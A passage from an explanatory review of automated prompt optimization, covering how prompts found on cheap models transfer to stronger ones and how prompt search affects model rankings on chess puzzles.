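Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. They ran a GEPA search in which a cheap model answered the questions and a strong model revised the prompts, then moved the finished prompts to more expensive models. In 36 of 48 comparisons, the transferred prompt did at least as well as one from a search run entirely on the more expensive model. With the Claude and GPT models, the cheap search cost 5.6 to 14 times less.

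The comparison partly reflects the choice of proposer. When Oved and colleagues ran a search entirely on one model, that model also revised the prompts, while the search on the cheap model always used a strong proposer. They attribute the benefit to the strong proposer. They also note that the method fails when the cheap model can barely do the task, and that no search can gain much when the expensive model is already near its limit. In that case, a transferred prompt can match the expensive model's own prompt only because neither makes much difference.

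The content of the prompts may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In Oved and colleagues' study, searches on cheap models tended to produce longer prompts with more explicit instructions than searches on expensive models did. Two of the four tasks required the model to find information in several documents, and explaining the procedure for doing this could help any model. A prompt that corrects one model's particular mistakes is less useful for a model that makes different ones. This explanation is uncertain because the studies differ in tasks, models and search methods.

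A prompt that contains facts about the task can help other models too, so successful transfer to another model doesn't prove that the prompt drew out an existing ability. If transfer fails, the original gain may still be real, because a prompt may suit only the model it was developed for.

### Reusing prompts and ranking models

A prompt found by search for an older model should be tested on a new model alongside a one-line instruction, since longer prompts lowered HotpotQA scores in Giummarra and colleagues' experiment. If the old prompt does well on held-out questions, its score is a valid lower bound on the new model's ability, even though the prompt was found for a different model. If it does badly, a new search may still find a better one.

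Prompts found by search can change how models rank. In the chess experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started at 26.3%, behind GPT-5.6 Luna at 31.7% and Muse Spark 1.2 at 31.9%. After the searches, Flash Lite's best average was 33.9% and Muse Spark's was 32.7%. None of the searches raised Luna's average. The search clearly closed a gap of more than five points, but Flash Lite's final lead over Muse Spark is about as large as the variation between runs. Lesort and colleagues also picked the best method for each model by its test score, which makes the final figures slightly too high.

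Lower bounds on two models' abilities can't establish which model is more capable. Flash Lite scored higher with its best prompt than Luna did with any prompt tested, but Luna might do better with an untested prompt. A ranking after a search describes what each model achieved with a given search method and budget, so fair comparisons fix both in advance. Also publishing each model's score with a minimal prompt would show how much the ranking depends on the search.

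The ranking also applies only to the task tested. Better prompts raised three models' scores on chess puzzles, but there was no clear evidence that they made the models better at playing chess. Lesort and colleagues had each model play up to ten moves from standard openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program, with and without its improved puzzle prompt. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B showed no significant reduction either.
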